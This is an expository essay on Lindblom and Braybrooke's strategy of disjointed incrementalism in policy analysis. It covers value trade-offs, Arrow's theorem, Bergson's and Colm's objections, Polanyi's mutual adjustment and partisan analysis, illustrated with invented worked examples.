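Small steps make it possible to predict from past experience. The analyst could forecast the cost of a 28-week limit closely because the ministry had once raised the limit from 24 weeks to 26. For a scheme that paid employers to hire the long-term unemployed, she would have had to rely on economic theory or on experience in another country. According to the University of Utah teaching page on the 1959 article, a succession of comparisons greatly reduces an analyst's reliance on theory. Small steps also limit the cost of mistakes. Her first recommendation was largely misdirected, but it committed the country to £11.8 million a year instead of £22.8 million.

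Small steps can also make it harder to learn. The two-week extension prevented about 300 cases of arrears out of 12,000, or 2.5 per cent. If the total normally varies by several hundred from year to year, the analyst can't tell from the total whether the extension did anything. She learned something only because she could look at individual cases. An eight-week extension would have cost more and relied on less reliable forecasts, but its effect would have been much easier to see. An analyst who wants to learn from experience therefore has some reason to prefer steps whose effects are large enough to measure, so the strategy's call for small steps is in tension with its call for repeated correction.

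Adjusting objectives and recasting the problem are both dangerous without serial analysis and outside critics, because an analyst who does either in a single, unreviewed study can make almost any policy look like a success. A remedial orientation also requires repeated analysis, since fixing one problem often causes another, as the faster payments did. But it helps the analyst too, because a specific complaint narrows the options, and the analyst knows to look again if the complaint persists.

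Serial analysis and fragmentation could each work without the rest of the strategy. A government could repeat a comprehensive study every five years, or several institutes could each attempt one, and a supporter of the comprehensive method would welcome both. Margin-dependent choice could probably work alone too, as long as the parts of the policy that the analyst holds fixed are sound.

Bendor's findings complicate the idea that the features need each other. He considered three components the most important: local search (looking for improvements only among options close to the present one), adaptation through repeated attempts, and spreading intelligence over many minds. He found that disjointed incrementalism has almost disappeared as a single strategy, while these components flourish in applied fields such as computer science and operations research. They often appear there alongside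 optimisation, the rule of choosing the best available option, which people usually associate with the comprehensive method.

The strategy's features can work separately in some settings. A program that plans delivery routes can start with any route, swap two stops, keep the change if the route gets shorter, and repeat this a million times. It needs no rival programs or revised objectives, because it can measure every route exactly and immediately, and a bad swap does no harm. The employment ministry gets one result a year, which other changes partly obscure, and its mistakes harm people. Braybrooke and Lindblom's claim that the features belong together is more plausible where feedback is slow and incomplete, as it usually is in public policy.

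### How the list changed

In 1961, Lindblom listed six characteristics of what he then called the incremental method. The 1963 book lists eight features, and his 1979 article, "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", lists a different set of six.

| Feature in 1963 | Lindblom in 1961 | Lindblom in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin-dependent choice | Two items: studying only the aspects in which options differ, and weighing values at the margin | Not on the list |
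| Few options | Politically relevant options, typically close to present policy | A few somewhat familiar options |
| Few consequences | A small number of the important values | Some of the important consequences |
| Objectives adjusted to policies | Evaluation mixed with factual analysis | Goals and values intertwined with the facts |
| Reconstructive treatment of data | Not on the list | Not on the list |
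| Serial analysis | Each choice seen as one in a succession | Trials, errors and revised trials |
| Remedial orientation | Not on the list | More concern with ills than with positive goals |
| Social fragmentation | Discussed separately, as coordination | Work spread over many partisan participants |

In 1961 Lindblom thought that the first three of his six characteristics were recognisable in the work of officials and of most academics with an interest in policy. Such analysts considered a short list of relevant options, attended only to differences, and expected to choose again. He argued that these three characteristics alone enormously simplify a policy problem. He had also already argued that other decision-makers might attend to what one of them ignored, but he treated this as a matter of how decisions are coordinated and did not include it among the six. By 1963 it was part of the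 strategy. This made it easier to defend what an analyst neglected, but it meant that nobody could judge from her work alone whether she was using the strategy well.

The book also added remedial orientation and the reconstructive treatment of data. The 1979 list kept remedial orientation but dropped reconstruction, perhaps because "revised trials" and the mixing of goals with facts seemed to cover it, though they don't quite. In the benefit example, the analyst could have raised the limit every year, from 28 weeks to 30 and then to 32, and adjusted her hopes each time, without ever asking whether the length of the benefit was the problem. Asking when arrears began helped most, and reconstruction is the feature that best describes that question.

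Margin-dependent choice also disappeared from the list but stayed in the theory. By 1979 Lindblom was calling the comparison of slightly different options "simple incremental analysis" and treating it as one part of disjointed incrementalism. His wording on options also became looser, since "somewhat familiar" covers more than "slightly different". For example, paying employers to hire the unemployed would be a large change in the analyst's country, but if neighbouring countries had done it for twenty years, the idea might be familiar enough to include.

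### Why it is a strategy, and how people misuse it

The strategy's eight features are less of a fixed procedure than the four steps of the comprehensive method, which come close, at least on paper, to setting out what to do, in what order and when to stop. The features come in no set order, and they don't specify how many options make a few, how small a step should be or how often to return to the problem. The analyst has to judge these from the case, including how much harm a mistake would do and how soon it would show. A rule that fixed the numbers in advance would need a justification, and working out the best numbers for every kind of problem would be the sort of comprehensive analysis that the strategy is meant to avoid.

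The strategy is also one of several ways to simplify, and an analyst can borrow from the others. Lindblom mentioned two in 1961. One was Herbert Simon's "satisficing", which means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. The analyst could set a target of, say, 11,000 cases of arrears and accept the first policy that she expects to meet it. The other was E. A. G. Robinson's wartime rule that planners should work in terms of the scarcest resource. If trained benefit staff were much harder to find than money, she could compare her options mainly by how many staff they needed. Jonathan Bendor prefers this kind of toolkit, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business profile of his research. In it, the components of incrementalism are rules of thumb for simplifying complex problems.

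Because the strategy is so flexible, people can describe nearly any incomplete analysis as an example of it. An official who adds two per cent to last year's budget without looking at the results has made a small change, considered few options and ignored most consequences, but he hasn't learned anything that would help him next year. Lindblom's later emphasis on deliberately chosen simplifications helps to distinguish this official from the benefits analyst, who can say what she left out and why, what she expected to happen, and what result would make her change course.

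The University of Utah page insists that the incremental nature of complex policy does not justify sloppy analysis. It advises building measures of success and review points into a programme and keeping future options open ("Don't burn the bridges in front of us"). The benefits analyst followed the first piece of advice, and without the charities' records of when arrears began, her second round would have been guesswork. An analyst who extended the limit every year without collecting such records would be repeating the same step, not doing serial analysis.

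The advice about bridges is easier to forget, because a step can be cheap and still close off alternatives. The first mile of a motorway takes up very little of a transport budget, but once it exists, a second mile looks better to an analyst comparing options at the margin than it would have before, and leaving the road unfinished looks wasteful. Every later comparison may be correct, and the country may still end up with a motorway that nobody would have chosen at the start. Before recommending a small step, an analyst therefore needs to ask how hard it would be to reverse, as well as forecasting its effects.

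An analyst also misuses the strategy when she relies on others without checking that they exist. The employment ministry was lucky that an audit office was looking at payment errors. In a country without such an office, an analyst using the same reasoning would have had to examine the errors herself, or at least warn the minister that nobody was doing so.

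## How can analysts choose without first ranking their values?

The benefits analyst in the employment ministry never ranked her values, but her recommendations imply roughly how much preventing a case of rent arrears was worth to her. When she proposed the 28-week limit, she was willing to spend £11.8 million to prevent an expected 800 cases, or about £15,000 a case. When she later proposed dropping week 28, she turned down the chance to prevent 160 cases for £5.8 million, or about £36,000 a case. If arrears were all she cared about, preventing a case was worth something between those two figures to her. She could not have named this range at the start, and she did not need it to make either recommendation.

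### Buying a car

Lindblom argued in his 1961 chapter that shoppers handle their values in the same way. A shopper compares a few purchases and takes the one she prefers, rather than working out her ideal mix of everything in the shop and buying whatever brings her closer to it. She doesn't need the indifference curves that economists use to describe her tastes, which join the combinations of goods, such as apples and oranges, that she would like equally well.

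Lindblom's longer example was a man buying a car. An economist could list the values a car serves, including speed, always having transport available, status, conformity, novelty, and the pleasures of colour and form. Under the comprehensive method, the buyer would decide what mix of these he wanted and then look for the car that supplied it. Lindblom thought the buyer made both decisions at once, when he bought the car. Asked how much speed he would give up for status, the buyer could do little more than point to the car he chose and the ones he rejected. Some of his values occurred to him only because he was looking at cars. He had not set out to satisfy his aesthetic sense, but in the showroom he found that he cared about it.

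Lindblom drew two lessons from this that don't fit together perfectly. One was that when people choose directly, their choices define part of their welfare function. The other was that people learn what they value by living with what they chose. Buyers sometimes discover after a month that they would have preferred the roomier car, and they could not be wrong in this way if buying a car simply defined what they wanted. It makes more sense to treat a choice as the buyer's best guess about his values, which he may later correct.

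### Inflation against unemployment

The administrator in Lindblom's 1959 article had to choose a policy to find out how many jobs he would trade for steadier prices. A committee that sets economic policy for a country with 30 million workers might, for example, be offered four options by its forecasters.

| Policy | Inflation | Unemployment | Extra people out of work, compared with the row above |
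|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.0% | 5.0% | – |
| Slightly tighter | 5.5% | 5.2% | 60,000 |
| Tighter | 5.0% | 5.5% | 90,000 |
| Much tighter | 4.5% | 5.9% | 120,000 |

If asked beforehand how many jobs a point of inflation was worth, the members would probably have had no answer. With the options in front of them, they choose the "tighter" policy, accepting the loss of 90,000 jobs to cut inflation by half a point but refusing to lose another 120,000 for the next half point. In present conditions, they therefore value a one-point cut in inflation at between 180,000 and 240,000 jobs. They can make this choice without deciding what they would give up if inflation were 20 per cent.

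The benefits analyst compared slightly different policies as a working step, but Lindblom also had a psychological reason for doing so. He doubted that anyone could make a reasoned choice between defence and welfare as a whole. Someone who weighs a rise in the defence budget against a ten per cent rise in welfare spending may believe he has reasoned his way to an answer that is in fact arbitrary. Lindblom advised comparing one newly proposed military project with one newly proposed welfare programme, and accepting whatever totals result. He admitted that his account of mental processes was loose, and he offered no experiments to support it. His advice also carries the risk that a legislature approving twenty attractive projects one at a time will spend more than any of its members wanted, so somebody has to watch the total. Lindblom accepted that people can make very rough judgements about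 totals.

### Agreeing on the policy but not on the reasons

Lindblom saw three ways in which people with different values can reach agreement when they deal directly with policies.

People who disagree about values in general may still agree about a small change. A socialist who regards work as a right and a banker who regards stable money as the foundation of a decent society might never agree on which matters more. Both might still think that, with inflation at 6 per cent, cutting it by half a point is worth the loss of 90,000 jobs. People also reconsider their values when they see what is possible, and this often brings them closer together. A member who was determined never to vote for higher unemployment may relent when she sees how fast pensioners' savings are shrinking. But Lindblom thought it much more important that people can support the same policy for conflicting reasons, like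 the voters who wanted the same tax cut. A member who wants to protect savers, one who wants to help exporters and one who hopes that house prices will fall can all vote for the tighter policy.

Agreement of this kind is the branch method's test of a good policy. In Lindblom's 1961 example, a government could easily recoup the cost of inspecting more income tax returns through the extra tax it collected. Some of those deciding want the money, some would be glad to see the income tax weakened, and others support the tax but dislike having officials look into people's private affairs. They eventually settle on a level of spending. The government has no single objective, only the different aims of the people who made the decision, so an economist who judges whether that level minimises the cost of achieving the government's objective has to bring in values of her own.

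People can agree on foolish things, so Lindblom held that agreement is a sufficient test only when it is voluntary and each participant has worked out his own costs, as he sees them from his limited point of view. He compared this with the way economists judge markets. They judge a country's output of shoes by whether people were free to compare, substitute and choose, not by whether the output itself seems wise. He thought that people could often judge public policy by its process too, but he noticed that his colleagues resisted the idea. Economists who accept that shoppers may have tastes unlike their own are tempted to call a government irrational when it spends less on research and education than they would like.

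Lindblom's condition has a good argument behind it. If everyone a policy affects accepts it freely and correctly understands what it will do to them, nobody expects to lose by it. The condition rules out bullying and agreement by people who haven't thought about their own interests, but not a shared mistake. Suppose a town council votes unanimously for a stadium because the mayor wants visitors, the treasurer wants rent and the sports clubs want a pitch. They have all worked out their costs carefully, but from the same attendance forecast, which turns out to be twice the true figure. Lindblom himself attributed much of the agreement in Congress over budgets to common prejudice or ignorance. Agreement is better evidence of a good policy when the participants have different sources of information as well as different interests. Even then, it protects only the people who take part, and which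 people's values are heard is a separate question about power.

The economist Gerhard Colm, commenting on Lindblom's chapter, thought that it left out the general interest. When Colm bought a refrigerator, he did not tell the dealer that a lower price would be good for economic growth. But a manufacturer who wants a bigger defence budget won't get far by saying that it would help his business. He needs support from people who don't share his interest, so he has to argue that the country would be safer. Colm accepted that every group's idea of the general interest reflects its own position, but he thought that people could not appraise many programmes without objectives such as growth, security and stability. If he was right, talking about values is more useful than Lindblom allowed. Three committee members can vote together for different reasons without discussing their values, but to win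 over a fourth, who has no savings, exports or house, they have to offer him a reason that he can accept.

### Bergson's objection

In 1961 the Harvard economist Abram Bergson also commented on the chapter. Lindblom had quoted Bergson's description of what a social welfare function covers, and had said that officials who choose at the margin don't use one. Bergson doubted that they could avoid using one. He argued that even the most restricted government action tends to have widespread effects, and that officials need some way of valuing all those effects.

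The committee's table looks simpler than it is because it has only two columns of values. Choosing the "tighter" policy over the "slightly tighter" one puts 90,000 people out of work. If each of them would have produced goods worth £30,000 a year, the country loses £2.7 billion of output a year. Valuing those goods at their market prices already commits the committee to the principle that things are worth what consumers will pay for them, which economists call consumers' sovereignty.

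On the other side, suppose people hold £400 billion in savings at fixed interest. With half a point less inflation, those savings keep £2 billion more of their value each year. But the borrowers who pay the interest lose the same £2 billion, because inflation reduces the real value of their debts more slowly. If a pound counts the same whoever has it, the committee has given up £2.7 billion of output and, on these figures, gained nothing in return. To defend its choice in these terms, it has to say that savers' pounds matter more than borrowers', which is a view about how income should be distributed. Bergson argued that someone who has settled how to value goods and has a general view on distribution has already gone as far as welfare economists usually go in defining a social welfare function.

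The car buyer avoids most of these problems. He knows from the price what he must give up, and he will drive the car himself, so he can rely largely on how he feels about it. He rarely has to decide how much his neighbour's comfort counts against his own. The committee's choice affects millions of people its members will never meet, and half a point of inflation has no price. Lindblom's comparison therefore supports his claim that people can choose sensibly without first ranking their values when the consequences are mostly their own, but it gives much less support to the claim that officials can do the same for everyone else.

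Bergson agreed that consumers and officials can often behave rationally without consciously applying a scale of values, but he thought public choices were so complex that officials would need some guiding principles, perhaps of a commonsense kind. He also thought that choices always repeat to some degree, and that this limits how far a rational person's values can vary. If the committee gives up 200,000 jobs to lower inflation by a point one year, and refuses to give up 20,000 for the same reduction the next year in much the same conditions, its members would be giving a poor explanation if they said they were still learning what they value.

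A little mathematics helps to show how far each of them was right. Write W for the welfare of society, which depends on a long list of things: x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. These might include jobs, the savings of the old and the incomes of borrowers. For a small change in policy, the change in welfare is approximately

ΔW ≈ w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + wₙΔxₙ

where Δx₁ is the change in the first thing on the list and w₁ is what one more unit of it is worth in present conditions. The weights describe the social welfare function W only near the state that the country is in now, so Lindblom was right that officials who make small changes can leave most of the function blank. But they still need a weight for everything that the policy changes, including one for a saver's pound and one for a borrower's. A small policy can change a great many things slightly. Bergson was therefore right that a small step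 does not necessarily mean a small number of value judgements.

Lindblom's remaining defence was that officials can leave most of the weights to one another. Bergson agreed that gathering information has costs, but wondered whether an official who relied on others in this way "might not often be disappointed".

### Should a government be consistent?

Suppose a country spends £20 million a year on railway safety, which prevents 5 deaths, and £20 million on road safety, which prevents 20. If extra road spending were as effective as the existing road spending, moving the railway money to the roads would save 15 more people a year. An economist would call the current spending inconsistent, because the government pays four times as much to prevent a death on the railways as on the roads.

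Lindblom did not think that government decisions, taken together, should be judged by their consistency. Different agencies pursue different aims, and he regarded the conflicts between their programmes as part of how they adjust to one another. Aims also change as people learn from each policy, so a record of past choices mixes several sets of aims. More fundamentally, he thought there were no "social" preferences that could be consistent or inconsistent. He therefore did not expect or want the record to be transitive, that is, to show a preference for A over C whenever it showed a preference for A over B and for B over C.

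The safety example suggests that this reply is sometimes good and sometimes poor. Passengers may dread train crashes more than car crashes, or think that a railway owes more care to people who have no control over the train. The higher spending would then reflect something they value. But if both safety departments simply want to prevent deaths, and neither has looked at the other's figures, 15 people die each year for a reason that nobody involved would defend. Comparing the two budgets would be enough to reveal this, but people who believe that consistency doesn't matter would have less reason to compare them.

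### Voting in circles

A theorem in the economist Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) gives some support to Lindblom's doubt about social preferences. Arrow remarked there that legislatures usually decide among several options by comparing one pair after another, as an incremental analyst does. His example was federal aid to education, on which recent Congresses had considered three options: no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and church schools.

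| Bloc | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of federal spending | No aid | Public schools only | Both |
| Supporters of public schools | Public schools only | Both | No aid |
| Supporters of church schools | Both | No aid | Public schools only |

The legislature starts with no aid to schools. Two of the three blocs would rather have aid to both kinds of school, so it adopts that. Then two blocs prefer to limit the aid to public schools, so it changes the law again. Now two blocs would rather have no aid, and the legislature is back where it began. Every bloc has consistent preferences and a majority supports every change, but the legislature can repeat this cycle forever.

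Arrow proved that the trouble is not limited to majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he asked which procedures can turn individual preferences into a collective ordering from better to worse, and found that none can while meeting some conditions that look reasonable. In the usual statement of the theorem, there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two. The procedure must work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers A to B, it must rank A above B. Its ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. It must not simply copy one person's ranking. And it must always produce a complete, transitive ordering, a condition that Arrow called collective rationality.

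Governments may avoid going round in circles, but no procedure of this kind can guarantee it. The risk is lower for small changes along one scale. If the options are benefit limits of 24, 26, 28 and 30 weeks, most people probably have a favourite and like the other limits less the further they are from it. If everyone does, the middle voter's favourite beats every other limit in a straight vote, and the voting settles there. The school options differ in kind and not just in degree, which makes a circle much easier to produce.

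Lindblom's test of voluntary agreement also prevents circles, but it would keep the legislature from changing whichever school policy it started with. Each change would need the consent of all three blocs, and at least one bloc would object to each alternative.

Lindblom thought that a transitive record of policy choices was not even desirable, and the philosopher Thomas Schwartz reached a related conclusion from Arrow's theorem. In *On the possibility of rational policy evaluation*, Schwartz (1970) argued that collective rationality must be the condition responsible for Arrow's contradiction. He allowed for information about how strongly people prefer one thing to another, and even for comparisons between one person's gains and another's. He also reduced the condition of collective rationality to a minimal form. The revised conditions still contradicted each other. He concluded that the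 idea of rational choice as choosing whatever is best was untenable even in this minimal form, and he proposed another conception.

Schwartz also applied the problem to individuals. A car buyer who judges three cars on cost, comfort and looks resembles a legislature with three blocs. If he always prefers the car that is better on two of the three criteria, he can prefer the first car to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. So the car buyer, whom Lindblom had presented as a sensible chooser, might have no consistent ranking either.

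But a contradiction among several conditions doesn't show which one to give up. The car buyer can resolve his circular preferences by deciding how many pounds a more comfortable seat is worth to him, then adding up the points for each car. A government willing to add up gains and losses across people could rank its policies this way. Anyone who thinks such sums make sense therefore has good reason to question Schwartz's other conditions before giving up on rankings. Lindblom's objection was more practical. If the House of Representatives adopted a rule for weighing its members' values against one another, the members would have bargained over the rule, just as they now bargain over policies. He thought this would only make the arbitrary element harder to see.

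### Utilitarianism without the sums

Utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best policy is the one that produces the most total welfare, looks like the comprehensive method turned into a moral theory, because it seems to need a forecast of all the consequences and a scale on which to add them up. Part of *A Strategy of Decision* deals with how the strategy bears on utilitarianism, a subject Braybrooke had already approached from the economists' side. According to Sherwin's *Introduction*, a chapter on Braybrooke's life and work, he wrote his dissertation on welfare and happiness, and the economist on his committee made him include a chapter on Arrow. The philosophers on the committee thought it "the hardest thing they ever had to read". His first publication, "Farewell to the New Welfare Economics", grew out of it. The new welfare economists had tried to judge policies without comparing one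 person's welfare with another's.

Some forty years after the book with Lindblom, Braybrooke (2004), in *Utilitarianism*, set out to repair the doctrine. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, held that statistical evidence about the consequences for the people affected should settle disputes over social policy. Braybrooke called this Bentham's master idea and wanted to keep it. He argued that the problem of not knowing all the consequences in advance vanishes if decisions are continually revised. This argument uses serial analysis to defend a moral theory. A government can act as a utilitarian without foreseeing everything a new benefit will do, because it can introduce the benefit, measure the effects and change it. This makes utilitarianism something a ministry could try to practise, but the problem doesn't vanish entirely, since a government can't revise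 away a harm that it never notices or cannot undo.

The other difficulty was adding up pleasure, and Braybrooke replaced the sums with a census. As Sherwin explains, people first agree on a minimum standard for some need, such as the calories and vitamins that an adult of a given size requires. Then they survey the whole population to see who falls short, and give priority to bringing everyone up to the standard. For example, in a town of 1,000 people where 100 have nowhere decent to live, one plan might house 40 of them and another might give the other 900 people larger gardens. Someone adding up pleasure might favour the gardens if the 900 enjoyed them enough, but someone taking a census of housing would choose the first plan regardless.

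Braybrooke added a rule from elementary statistics that nobody may change a group's membership just to get a better result. Critics have accused utilitarians of having to welcome the deaths of a town's most miserable residents, because average happiness would rise. Under Braybrooke's rule, the dead stay in the count, so their deaths cannot raise the average.

He also stopped using utility as the main measure of a policy. Sherwin reports that he thought utilitarians were right to consider everyone's welfare, but that utility was too problematic a measure. He put needs first, and distinguished those people have throughout life, such as food, shelter and sleep, from those that arise only from the particular goals they pursue. He wanted governments to meet the first kind before anything else, without letting vocal demands for the second distract them, and then to leave people as much room as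 possible to follow their own preferences. The public would decide in open debate what counted as a need and what the minimum should be.

Braybrooke therefore ended up with a short ranking of values, settled before anyone compares policies. It is much less than the complete ranking the comprehensive method requires, and public debate can revise it, but it is the sort of guiding principle that Bergson thought officials needed. It also helps avoid circular rankings of policies. If one plan houses more people than a second, and the second more than a third, then the first houses more than the third, so a census of a single need always gives a consistent order. The order breaks down when needs compete. If one plan would house 40 people and another would properly feed 50, the two censuses favour different plans, and the official has to choose without a common scale.

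## How can many separate analysts make up for what each leaves out?

Nobody had asked the audit office to check the benefits analyst's work on rent, but it caught the payment errors she had missed. The strategy depends on this happening regularly. If only one analyst studies a problem and ignores important consequences, the analysis is poor, but several analysts who ignore different consequences may together cover most of them. Lindblom thought that people missed this because of the fallacy of composition. They assumed that a process made up of one-sided decisions must itself be one-sided. He had made the claim more boldly in 1959. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, he held that every important value has a watchdog, and that a system of watchdogs often secures "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than anyone could achieve by trying to think of everything.

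Political scientists in the pluralist tradition had long valued independent groups as a safeguard against anyone gaining too much power. Lindblom said he was following them but asking instead whether the same arrangement helps people choose rationally. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* identifies this as his addition to the usual pluralist case. This addition needs its own argument, because a country can be safe from tyranny and still make bad decisions about, for example, where to build roads.

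### The highway programme

Lindblom's main example, from 1961, begins with a President and some advisers agreeing to spend far more on highways to strengthen national defence, relieve congestion and help the economy grow. They ignore whether the fifty states will be treated equally, how many more people will die on the roads, what will happen to the profits of existing toll roads, and which homes and parks the new roads will destroy. They also ignore more remote effects, such as changes in furniture sales, family life and churchgoing.

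When the programme reaches Congress, or even before, representatives of the states and the toll-road authorities speak up for some of the neglected values. They and the programme's backers may immediately agree on changes, such as adding a formula for sharing the money among the states. This agreement doesn't require the President to care about toll-road profits or the toll-road authorities to care about defence.

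Other groups wait until Congress is debating the programme, and some approach the officials who carry it out. A residents' association may form only when surveyors turn up in the street, and by then the only open question may be which side of the park the road will run along.

Years later, churchmen notice that too many people go driving on Sundays instead of attending services, and they look for ways to counter this. Lindblom thought they could do so without ever connecting the low attendance with the highway programme.

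That last stage is the most original part of the example and also the shakiest. The churchmen don't need to know why people left if moving the service to Saturday evening brings them back. They do need to know if only less traffic would help, because otherwise they may blame television and spend ten years campaigning against it. A more serious gap is that nobody in the story takes up road deaths, which are on Lindblom's list of ignored consequences.

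Lindblom said he meant only to show that decisions can be rational even when each decision-maker ignores important values, as long as someone attends to those values. He didn't think he had to show that all values get equal consideration, or that every value bears on every decision, because the comprehensive method doesn't achieve that either. The example shows that one office's neglect of a value doesn't prove irrationality, but it doesn't show how often someone else attends to that value.

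### Studying a problem and settling it

The highway story combines two processes that can occur separately: the social fragmentation of analysis, in which many people study the same problem, and partisan mutual adjustment, in which decision-makers respond to one another. Lindblom developed his account of mutual adjustment at length in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965). According to Wikisum's *Lindblom*, a set of graduate students' notes on that book, he argued that people can coordinate without a coordinator, a dominant common purpose, or rules that fully prescribe how they treat one another.

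Analysis can be fragmented without any mutual adjustment, as when a prime minister reads reports on a road scheme from five rival institutes and then decides alone. Mutual adjustment can also happen with hardly any fragmentation of analysis. Two coalition parties might trade a road for a railway line while both rely on the same finance ministry forecast.

The strategy needs both analysis and influence. If a university team shows that a road will cause 40 deaths a year and nobody with influence over the road takes an interest, the finding changes nothing. If the toll-road authorities have influence but no analysis, they may win compensation for losses that never occur. The two are easy to confuse because a legislator may both study a problem and vote on it. But having many policy institutes doesn't show that officials respond to them, and frequent bargaining doesn't show that anybody has studied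 what the bargainers overlooked.

Lindblom saw that his defence of omissions commits him to some kind of decentralised adjustment. He excused each official's omissions on the grounds that the way decisions are coordinated makes up for them. A central coordinator could in principle use the incremental method, comparing a few options and ignoring most consequences, but he found this difficult to defend, since nobody above the coordinator would make up for her omissions.

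### The debt to Polanyi

Lindblom took much of his account of coordination from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, and cited his essay "Manageability of Social Tasks", from *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Jacobs explains in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951* that Polanyi began working on the subject in response to a British movement that wanted governments to direct scientific research towards practical social needs. Polanyi distinguished the order an authority imposes, as on soldiers on parade, from the order that arises when people freely adjust to what others have done. He thought planning was usually more efficient for organising a small group, but that large numbers of people could be ordered only by adjustment. His examples of adjustment were competitive markets, in which one producer's decision alters the prices others face; the common law,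 in which judges respond to earlier judges; and science.

Polanyi also described the process mathematically. In a passage that Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020) quotes, he observed that people can often approximate the solution to a problem with many interacting centres by "dealing with one centre at a time" while treating the others as fixed for the moment. He called this a perfect paradigm of coordination by independent mutual adjustments.

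A small example shows how the method works and when it fails. In the city with the traffic problem, suppose that the parking office sets the hourly price so that a few spaces are always free, and the bus office runs enough buses to avoid crowding. With more buses, fewer people drive, so the parking office can charge less. With dearer parking, more people take the bus, so the bus office needs more buses. If p is the price in pence and b the number of buses, the two offices' rules might be

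p = 500 − 2b

b = 40 + 0.25p

Neither office knows the other's rule. With 70 buses running, the parking office sets a price of 360p. The bus office then needs 130 buses, which lets the parking office cut the price to 240p, after which 100 buses are enough. The price then goes to 300p, 270p and 285p, each change half the size of the one before, and settles at 280p with 110 buses. Neither office then wants to change anything, though nobody has solved the two equations together.

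If the bus office has to respond three times as strongly to the price, adding 0.75 of a bus per penny instead of 0.25, each swing is one and a half times as large as the last, and the offices move further and further from a settlement. Polanyi's method fails here because the two problems affect each other too strongly.

If the parking office moves only halfway to the price it thinks it needs each time, the swings shrink to a quarter of their size at every round. The strategy uses small steps because their effects are easier to predict, and they can also stop separate offices from overreacting to one another. They don't help when the offices push each other in the same direction. If two regions keep undercutting each other's business taxes to attract firms, smaller cuts only make the tax rates fall more slowly.

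Even when the two offices settle, they satisfy only their own aims. A night-shift nurse with no bus home may be spending a large part of her wages on parking at 280p an hour. The offices will never take account of her as they adjust to each other unless somebody raises her situation with them.

### Ignoring, deferring and manipulating

Polanyi seems to have assumed that people who adjust to one another recognise a common problem and mean to cooperate, though Lindblom suspected that he wavered on this. Lindblom dropped the assumption and treated decision-makers as partisans who hold different values and may not agree that there is a problem. He thought this description fitted incremental analysts particularly well, because an analyst who simplifies her work by focusing on a few values becomes a partisan for them, whether or not she means to. He distinguished atomistic, deferential and strategic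 adjustment, and expected most groups to use all three at once.

In atomistic adjustment, a group makes decisions without considering their effects on others, as a small firm in a competitive market does. For example, highway planners may ignore wildlife conservationists, who then have to change their plans when the road is built, perhaps by buying land for a reserve somewhere else. The two groups' decisions are linked even though the groups have never spoken. Lindblom accepted that a series of such responses might settle down, as in the parking example, but did not claim that it must.

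A group that adjusts deferentially avoids any policy that would harm another group. People leave certain choices to their friends, and officials leave one another areas of authority, partly from custom and partly for fear of retaliation. In Lindblom's example, some members of Congress drop an aim that would challenge the President's programme, and the President sometimes gives way to a coalition in Congress. Deference avoids conflict, but it can also prevent analysis. If highway officials never propose a route through farmland because the agriculture department would object, nobody finds out whether the route would have been worth the lost crops.

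Strategic adjustment means trying to change what others do by persuading them, exchanging threats and promises, or getting in their way. Lindblom cited the Pick-Sloan plan for the Missouri River as a product of bargaining between the Army Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation. The engineers mainly wanted to control floods and improve navigation on the lower river, while the bureau wanted water for irrigation and power further up. In 1944 they merged their rival plans, largely by keeping most of the projects from each. Groups that cannot make decisions themselves form alliances with those that can. Lindblom gave the example of the National Wildlife Association and the American Forestry Association, which were on opposite sides and both sought legislators as allies.

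The Missouri bargain is a less reassuring example than Lindblom's brief mention suggests. Each agency looked after what the other had neglected, which is how he thought adjustment should work. But the plan's Garrison Dam flooded the valley where most people on the Fort Berthold Indian reservation lived. They objected and received some compensation, but the reservoir still covers their farmland.

Lindblom's strongest argument for dividing analysis among many people is that, whatever the defects of the result, nobody has to carry out an analysis beyond human ability. The parts can affect each other without anyone understanding the whole problem or collecting the facts that a central coordinator would need, and the participants don't have to agree on their objectives. Coordination comes about as a by-product, as it does in a market.

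### Arguing on an opponent's terms

Persuasion uses the study of a problem to help settle it. Lindblom's example was a senator who wants lower taxes and has to win over a colleague who favours high spending. The senator points to facts that favour a tax cut, or argues that a cut would serve something his colleague already wants, rather than starting with a search for values they share. Lindblom later called the work behind such arguments partisan analysis.

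Suppose a housing charity wants to keep the three-week wait for unemployment benefit, while the finance ministry cares mainly about money. The ministry has already heard about the misery of eviction, so the charity estimates what the shorter wait saves the state. It finds that about one in ten cases of rent arrears ends in eviction, and that rehousing an evicted family costs £9,000. The shorter wait prevented 1,600 cases of arrears, so it saved about £1.4 million, nearly half of the £3 million the ministry spends on extra staff. The ministry's own analyst has every reason to check this, and replies that the charity left out the £6 million in mistaken payments.

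Nobody in this exchange is neutral, but it produced two facts that belong in a good analysis of the benefit, and a single neutral analyst might have missed both. The charity studied the cost of evictions only because its opponent cared about costs, and the opponent looked for errors because it didn't want to lose. This is probably Lindblom's best mechanism for getting neglected consequences studied, since it gives people a motive to look for what their opponents left out.

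The process has a typical weakness too. The charity chose its argument to suit the people who control the money, so its report left out the children who had to change schools after an eviction. When every group argues in terms that the finance ministry accepts, their analyses all reflect the ministry's idea of what matters and vary less than the groups do. The process also needs someone on each side with the means to reply.

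### Cars before roads

Hirschman and Lindblom (1962), in *Economic development, research and development, policy making*, compared Lindblom's view of policy with arguments from two other fields. One set of arguments came from Albert Hirschman, an economist who had worked on development in Colombia. The other came from economists at RAND, chiefly Burton Klein and William Meckling, who had studied how the military develops new weapons. All of them defended practices that planners tend to regard as wasteful and disorderly.

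Hirschman criticized the theory of balanced growth, which held that a poor country had to expand many industries together because each would need the others as suppliers and customers. Ellerman's *Hirschmanian Themes of Social Learning and Change* quotes Hirschman's reply that a country able to do this "would not be underdeveloped in the first place". The theory assumed the abilities that the country still needed to acquire. Hirschman agreed that cars and highways are not much use without each other, but he thought a country could expand one first and rely on the resulting pressure to bring about the other.

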